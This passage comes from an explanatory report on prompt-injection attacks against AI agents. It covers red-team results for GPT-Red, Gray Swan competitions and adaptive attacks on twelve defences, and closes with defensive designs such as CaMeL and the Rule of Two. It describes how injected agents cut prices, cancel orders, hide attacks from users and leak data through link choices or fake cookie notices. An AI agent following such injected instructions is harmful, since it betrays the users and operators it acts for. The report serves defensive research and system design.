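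OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated version. Its attacks then worked on the real machine. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and the largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in environments that OpenAI kept out of the training. Because the model had trained against the same attacker, the rate may be a poor guide to how often it would fail against an attacker with a different style.

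The average can also hide a stronger kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found one that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that its success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%". The overall average could still be 0.05% if an attack that worked several times in a hundred made up only a small part of the attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan tested Astra separately with 1,810 attacks from its competitions. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 tries was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

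### Why these rates don't make a league table

The table gives the main results with the conditions behind them.

| Model | Test | Tries | Safeguards | Share of tries that succeeded | At least one success |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | None added | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
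| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 per scenario | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 per scenario | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 10 per scenario | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 10 per scenario | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% | – |
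| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.05% | – |

The Gray Swan rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) are not directly comparable, even though both allow 15 tries and come from the same firm's competitions. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both developers' cards, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. OpenAI's set includes attacks from a later competition round, and the safeguards may also have differed because Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services.

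Scaling Astra's 8.5% down by the same proportion would give 6.3%, but that assumes the change of attacks affects every model equally, and attacks in such a collection work better against some models than others. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest, because competitors developed some of the attacks on that model.

Comparing one developer's figures over time can be just as misleading. In an earlier post on browser use, Anthropic reported a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment. For the later Opus 4.8, the rate without safeguards was 31.5%. Anthropic had changed the test in the meantime, using different scenarios and professional attackers, so the increase doesn't show that the newer model was four times as vulnerable.

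Some developers can't be placed in the table. After Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026, VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures and found that Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had published results on AgentDojo, the environment whose original attacks had made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look resistant.

Models are easier to compare when one developer tests them with the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards, though their ranking may not hold for another kind of work. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 during coding succeeded slightly less often than attacks on Opus 5, at 0.45% compared with 0.56%. In the browser, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, eight times as often as on Opus 5.

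## Attackers who adapt: twelve defences tested again, and public attack competitions

When CAISI's red teamers raised one model's hijacking rate from 11% to 81%, they used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. Developers had mostly tested their defences with easier attacks, either replaying lists of known ones or running general-purpose attack programs without fitting them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The 14 researchers include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

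### One loop, four kinds of attacker

All of these attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by trying it on the target, selects the most promising, and updates the method for writing the next batch. Against the shop's assistant, the attacker would send several differently worded emails, see which came closest to triggering a refund, and base the next emails on those.

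The score has to measure partial progress. If it recorded only success or failure, every early attempt would score zero, and the search would have no basis for choosing which attempts to build on. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model read the target's response and rate the attempt from 1 to 10.

In the search version of the loop, a language model reads earlier attempts and the responses to them, then writes eight new candidates at a time. It can use up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning version, the loop also uses the scores to retrain the attacking model, so it gets better at beating one specific defence. The gradient version uses the target model's internal values to calculate which wording changes would help, so it needs a copy of the model. The researchers consider this approach unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.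 In the fourth version, people do all the steps.

An automated attacker can also learn to score well without really testing the defence. In one experiment, it found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

### Twelve defences and what happened to them

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model still follows it. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters built on classifiers. The remaining two depend on a secret. One, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from an injection.

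Training on known attacks gave little protection. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against two other trained defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also bypassed Data Sentinel, the other defence with a secret, every time, although Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in the original tests.

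The researchers compared one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks with their search attack on 80 scenarios, using the defences that suit AgentDojo. The table gives the results for two models and the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the Gemini assistant completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
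|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

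The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search attack beat the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence, and could not have told the seven defences apart.

The low attack success rates that made some defences look good were also due in large part to the underlying model. Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the input with special delimiters, cut the fixed attack's success rate to 1% when combined with MetaSecAlign, but the rate was already only 5% with MetaSecAlign alone. With Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference.

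PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the assistant completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even this modest advantage if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

In the scenarios where the search beat undefended Gemini, it took a median of only 13 queries to find a working attack, and PIGuard raised the median to 46. The researchers left out defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside content, because the attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of these scenarios.

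### People against the program

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, and tried again. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged participants to keep refining them. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was in place.

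The competition and the search attack shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people could work on a scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

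Success rates per submission from such a contest are hard to interpret. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. The defence probably did not help the attackers. More skilled participants may have spent longer on the defended version, or participants may have reused attacks that had just worked elsewhere.

### Why a fixed list flatters a model

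A published list contains attacks that worked on earlier systems. Developers train new models on such attacks and choose defences that stop them, so a good score on the list may show only that the developer prepared for the test.

The same objection applies to any security test, but it matters less when the component follows a written rule. For example, a tester who reads the code that caps a refund at the price of the order can try an amount below the cap, one above it, a negative amount and an order that does not exist. The code treats all amounts above the cap alike, so a few tests cover millions of inputs. If the rule has a gap, such as the form of link that Copilot's filter missed, someone can find it by comparing the rule with the kinds of input it should cover.

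Nobody can sort the inputs to a language model into groups like these, because even correcting a misspelling may change the result, as in the Comet audit. A tester can therefore infer little from a refusal about how the model will respond to the next wording. Testing with a fixed list covers only a few wordings, whereas an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose a better wording. The learned filters in the table have the same weakness because they are also language models, though smaller ones.

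### Two public competitions

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute have tested agents on a much larger scale by letting the public attack them for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another held in late 2025, with advice from CAISI and several developers.

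| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring competition, participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their operators' policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could chat with the agent directly or plant text in the data it read. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%.

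These are shares of user sessions, and they average 12.7% over both kinds of attack. Dividing the successes by all 1.8 million attempts in the same competition gives 3.4%, so a reader needs to know which figure a report is using.

The later competition covered only indirect injection and added the condition that the agent's reply must not reveal the attack. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results.

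Dziemian and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the spring. They also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. A company that runs two assistants on related models should therefore not rely on the second to resist attacks that beat the first.

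Attacks also sometimes failed when replayed on the same model they had originally worked on. The organisers tried each attack only once per model, so some of the recorded failures and successes were due to chance.

Gray Swan has since held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A separate three-week contest pays for attacks on agents in the software that customers use.

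### Do larger or newer models resist better?

In the spring 2025 competition, Zou and colleagues found little connection between a model's resistance to attack and its size, ability or release date. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. In the later competition, more capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but with only 13 models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be chance. The developer mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2.

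Within a family, the larger model often resists attacks better, though not on every test. Schneier on Security quotes Gray Swan results for the three versions of GPT-5.6, in which attackers allowed 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own test of indirect injections puts them in the opposite order, with 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

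Newer models from some companies have clearly improved. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions. They take this as a sign that human red teaming may be close to its limit. But replaying attacks saved from a past competition tests the models against a fixed list, so the figure does not measure what the same people could do against the new models.

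Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker is a swarm of 16 language-model agents. The agents work in eight teams, share notes and a leaderboard, and may query the target 320 times in all. In each of 100 invented scenarios, they try to make the target call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass merely by recognising that an action was dangerous.

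When Gemini 4 Argon powered the swarm, it broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 scenarios, the newer 3.8 Flash in 90, and Argon itself in 34. This progress did not extend to three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the swarm broke in 99 scenarios each.

Newer models also make better attackers. With a limit of 150 queries, swarms running on the weaker Flash models failed against Argon in all or nearly all scenarios, while a swarm running on Argon succeeded in 13. A company that tested Argon with last year's attacker could have found no successful attacks.

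These figures overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers switched off Google's separate injection defences. In a smaller experiment on AgentDojo, they left those defences on and used a weaker attacker with 25 queries. The attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

### Did the attackers have it too easy?

Dziemian and colleagues concede that their participants knew more than a real attacker would. The participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off their filters. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack.

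There is good evidence that such advantages matter. When Kurakin and colleagues let a swarm read Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning, the share of scenarios in which the model resisted attack fell from 73% to 61%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so an attacker who cannot query the real target is at a serious disadvantage. Knowing the defence also helps. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes coding assistants that read a defence's code and wrote attacks to suit it, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

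The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues apply this principle to defences for language models, arguing that the designer should assume the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A cipher can meet this standard because its security rests on a key, which its owner can keep secret and replace. A hidden prompt is a poor substitute for a key if attackers can get past it by trial and error.

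The test of MELON is the most direct measurement of how much secrecy helps a defence. On one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. Secrecy stopped some attacks but could not make a weak defence strong. Participants in the human competition broke every challenge without knowing which defences they faced. Yair likewise got past Google's new checks on Gemini without the inside knowledge that the residual-risk scores had assumed.

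The published success rates also fall short of an upper bound. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate of 8.5%. The average also includes attempts by beginners. GPT-Red later outperformed human red teamers on scenarios from the same competition. The total number of successes was still rising steadily when the competition closed, so the participants had not run out of attacks.

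The objection is right that none of these rates predicts how often criminals will succeed. A company can also limit an attacker's tries by capping messages from each sender and watching its logs, and neither measure depends on keeping the defence secret. But a well-informed attacker is the right one for testing whether a defence works. Willison (2026) takes a similar view of a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thinks training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

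### What a test report should say about its attackers

An attack success rate means little unless the report describes the attackers. It should describe their skill first, because the same model can look unbreakable to one attacker and not to another, as Argon did. It should give the testers' relevant experience and the name and version of any model that wrote attacks for them.

The attackers' budget, in working days and computing costs, shows how hard they tried. The report should list the number of tries per scenario separately, because the strongest swarm broke Argon more than twice as often with 320 queries as with 150. It should also say whether the attackers saw each response before writing the next attempt, since OpenAI found that this works better than the same number of independent tries. Carrying lessons from one scenario to the next helps even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack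 in 35% of scenarios when the Argon swarm started without any stored strategies, but in only 5% when the swarm could save what worked and use it in later scenarios.

Access covers what the attackers could change, see and know. OpenAI's description of GPT-Red is a good example to follow. In it, the attacker may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, usually sees the user's latest message and the original content, and can query the target a limited number of times. The attacker sometimes also sees the target's token probabilities and full record of actions. If the budget allows, testers should run the attack both with and without knowledge of the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with MELON.

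Testers who stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of tries overestimate the success rate on average. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average report is −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*). For a true rate of 5%, that is about 16%, because a few testers succeed on their first try and report 100%. Testers who find nothing should say whether they stopped because they ran out of time or ideas.

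For the shop's assistant, the entry might read as follows. Two testers who had broken similar assistants before worked for ten days with the help of a named attacking model. They could send emails but not edit the order database. They knew the prompts and filters and saw every tool call. They tried 200 times to cause each of six kinds of harm, revising the email after each response, and made all 200 attempts even when an earlier one had worked.

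## Assuming the model is compromised: the CaMeL design

The success rate in a report applies only to the attackers who were tested, however well the report describes them. A worst-case analysis avoids this limit by assuming that an attacker already controls the model.

David C argues that developers should start by assuming the model is compromised. Security engineers call a high-privilege program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into acting for them. They can fix this in ordinary software, for instance by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't reliably tell whose request it is reading, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and wants developers to limit the damage with safeguards in ordinary code. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases but few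 were protected against it.

His view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is a judgement based on how current models work. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives some mathematical support, but its impossibility theorems apply only to protective wrappers that meet certain conditions. They don't cover changes to a model's training or to the system's architecture. A company that has to decide now doesn't need to know whether a complete fix is impossible, since nobody can yet guarantee that a model will resist every injection.

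### A mail assistant in the attacker's hands

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the attacker choose everything the model outputs, and ignore its training, its prompt and any classifier.
2. List every action the surrounding code would carry out in response.
3. List the data within reach of those actions.
4. State the harm to the people affected.
5. Remove permissions or add checks in ordinary code, and repeat the analysis until the remaining harm is acceptable.

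A hypothetical assistant can read an employee's mail, fetch web pages and send mail. Its code carries out any call the model makes, so the model can retrieve any of her messages, load any web address, and send any text to anyone from her account. The code also displays whatever the model writes, including images, which is how the EchoLeak attack got data out of Copilot.

The assistant can reach years of correspondence, including login codes and password-reset links for other accounts. An attacker can request a reset on the employee's other accounts and have the assistant forward the links. If the code that fetches pages runs inside the company's network, the attacker may also be able to read internal pages. The worst case is the loss of the mailbox and every account the employee can reset by email, along with fraud in her name, such as sending customers new bank details.

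The developers can now add checks, each of which takes something away from the user.

| Check in ordinary code | What the attacker can no longer do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Send only to people she has written to before | Mail her secrets to a stranger | First messages to new people |
| Fetch pages only from a fixed list of sites | Put her secrets in a web address on their own server | Most of the web |
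| Show answers as plain text | Leak data through images or links | Pictures and clickable links |
| Send a message only after she approves its exact text and recipient | Send mail she hasn't seen | Automatic replies |

With all four checks in place, the attacker can still put a lie in an answer, or draft a fraudulent message that she approves without reading it closely. The company has to decide whether it can accept those risks.

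Each check should be treated with as much suspicion as the model. A developer who finds the list of allowed sites too strict might let the assistant follow any link that already appears in an email or on a page, as long as the model doesn't compose the address. But an attacker can publish a page with 1,000 links to their own server, and a compromised model can then send them one of 1,000 values by choosing which link to fetch. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so two fetches are enough to reveal it.

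Testers can try such checks by sending them a compromised model's tool calls, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) did in AgentDojo runs. Some of these attacks failed even without a defence, for example because the agent had not yet retrieved the data the attack needed.

### Two short rules

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the analysis to a warning against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily steal data from an assistant that has all three. The mail assistant does, because its inbox holds private data, anyone can send mail to it, and the assistant can send data out by sending mail or fetching pages. Its developers could avoid this combination by removing both ways out, or by letting the assistant read only mail and pages from trusted sources.

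The trifecta covers only data theft. If the developers remove sending and fetching but let the assistant delete mail, no data can leave, but instructions in a stranger's email could still make the assistant empty the inbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case too. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
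- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. Deleting mail changes something, so the assistant could no longer do it without supervision.

The Rule of Two doesn't prevent all deception. The assistant may read both strangers' mail and private mail as long as it can't act by itself, so a stranger's email could make it report false bank details for a supplier. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking. The rule also permits an agent with no private data to post on websites, and an attacker could use a malicious page to make such an agent spread spam. Neither rule is designed for harm that a model causes without an attacker. The five-step procedure covers such harm because the analyst never asks why the model produced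 an output.

David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the mail assistant opened a stranger's email, it could do only what the employee would let a stranger do.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this rule for agents that follow a fixed plan. The proof assumes that the attacker decides which outside text the language model obeys and when, while a monitor in ordinary code allows or refuses each tool call. The agent counts as secure if the attacker learns nothing they couldn't learn from an identical agent whose language model never obeys outside text. A scheduling assistant whose job includes telling strangers when the user is free can therefore do so and still count as secure.

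Dongol shows that any such agent is secure if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection makes a single tool call and that the attacker can't time the agent's steps. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool only after the agent has read a stranger's email, an injected call can run first and send out whatever was already in the agent's memory.

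When the lock is in the right place, the mail assistant can't reply to the email it has just read. Dongol points out that a monitor would also count as secure if it refused every call, so developers must check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", lets an assistant keep using its tools after reading untrusted content. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains how CaMeL improves on his 2023 "dual LLM" design.

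In the older design, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never sees outside content. A quarantined model with no tools reads that content, and the privileged model refers to the results by name without reading them.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the user asked for, but sends the document to the attacker.

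CaMeL adds labels and checks to catch this. If the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: get the email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
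3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities. The address comes from an untrusted email, so it gets an untrusted label too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, a small function that examines the arguments and their labels. The policy for sending mail might allow only trusted recipients and ask the user about anyone else.

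An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the quarantined model has no tools and the plan has no forwarding step. If the email gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the plan still reaches the sending step, but the recipient is untrusted, so the policy requires the user's approval before the message is sent.

### What the plan stops and what the policies stop

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity. Untrusted content can't add a tool call to the plan, even if an attacker controls the quarantined model completely. That content can still influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, and it can change the values the plan passes to its tools, so CaMeL relies on its policies alone to protect those values.

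*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the attacks in AgentDojo's simulated bank to see how much depends on each part of the design. Of 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 need a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Separating the two models is normally enough to stop these. In the other 47, the plan may already include the call, and the attacker only has to change the recipient or the amount.

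The separation failed in one task, where the user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that had a command for each tool and ran whichever commands the file specified, so an attacker could use the file to call the tools when the policies were switched off. CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished with the policies on.

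CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter enforces the policies correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the enforcement. For example, the interpreter updates a variable's label only when the plan assigns a value to it. A plan could set a variable to "rich", change it to "poor" if the bank balance is low, and send an email if the variable is still "rich". When the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so the variable never gets a "secret" label. The policy then allows the email, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high.

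They also found that CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could leak the secret one bit at a time. A stranger can't dictate such a plan by email, so these leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection. But CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter being correct, and Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent language, with machine-checked proofs, to close such gaps.

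### Fewer tasks, more waiting

CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, though estimates of the loss vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite an early result in which CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the restrictions seem to hinder better planners less. All of these runs had the policies switched off.

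The policies further reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. In the simulated bank, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% of tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so both figures are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that on the whole of AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and none of 629 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59 tasks and let four attacks through. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

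In some of the lost tasks, the user wants the system to act on details in untrusted content, for example by paying the amount stated in a bill to the recipient it names. A policy that refuses untrusted recipients will also block payment of legitimate bills. In other tasks, the privileged model plans badly because it must write code to process a tool's output before seeing that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

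CaMeL also takes more computing and time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another comparison by the developers of a competing design, CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run and their design took 4.3.

### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

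Products now often split work between agents, but CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, including the injection, into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the injection as part of a trusted request and planned the extra email.

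The researchers fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still beat it.

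CaMeL is harder to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the agent must look at each screen to know what to do next. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write one long plan with a branch for everything it might encounter, from cookie notices to failed clicks. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance that the strongest models reach without this restriction.

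Attackers can exploit the extra branches. Most plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked it and was taken to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Policies help little here because a click has no fixed effect, whereas a call to the mail tool always sends mail.

Another shortcoming is that CaMeL's policies examine each tool call separately, as it happens, so they can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking every path through the plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

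### What still gets through

Manipulated text can reach the user even if all the code works as intended. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF with a line telling the user to forward the file to an outside address that looks like a finance department's. The assistant may repeat the line in its summary, and the user may follow it. CaMeL allows this because the user asked to see her own documents. Since the interpreter already records the source of each value, an assistant could at least show which statements came from a stranger.

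Labels also cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. In tests of Garby and colleagues' language, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, which is a mistake if she pastes a stranger's text into it.

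The policies are another weak point because somebody must write one for every tool and keep it correct. A policy that trusts everyone in the address book gives no protection if the mail program automatically adds each new sender to the address book. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

When a policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed, the user has to decide, and people who see many permission requests stop reading them. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. To reduce the number of requests, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes planning tasks so that fewer actions break a policy, and asking the user only about the ones that do.

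Security also depends on what the user approves. In an example from Dongol, Alice approves her assistant's reply, but the monitor records only that the next message may be sent. If the model follows an injected instruction first, it can use her approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. Approving the exact message prevents that leak. An attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text, but that is a far smaller loss.

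### Products that need all three

People want assistants that clear an inbox overnight or deal with whatever a customer asks. Such products need private data, untrusted content and the power to act, so assuming total compromise seems to rule them out. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some uses that are in high demand, such as background work where asking a human is disruptive or ineffective. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a 2025 collection of safer designs as acknowledging that its patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Most of the defences surveyed in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) can't handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

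A strict check can also make a product worse without visibly making it safer. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), two recent models resisted every attack on their own, though the attacks were all of one known kind. Adding a strict list of permitted payees cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

Some developers already rely on defenses that make attacks less likely to succeed. Willison reports that Anthropic has made auto mode, a classifier-based protection, the default for most paid plans of Claude Code, its programming agent.

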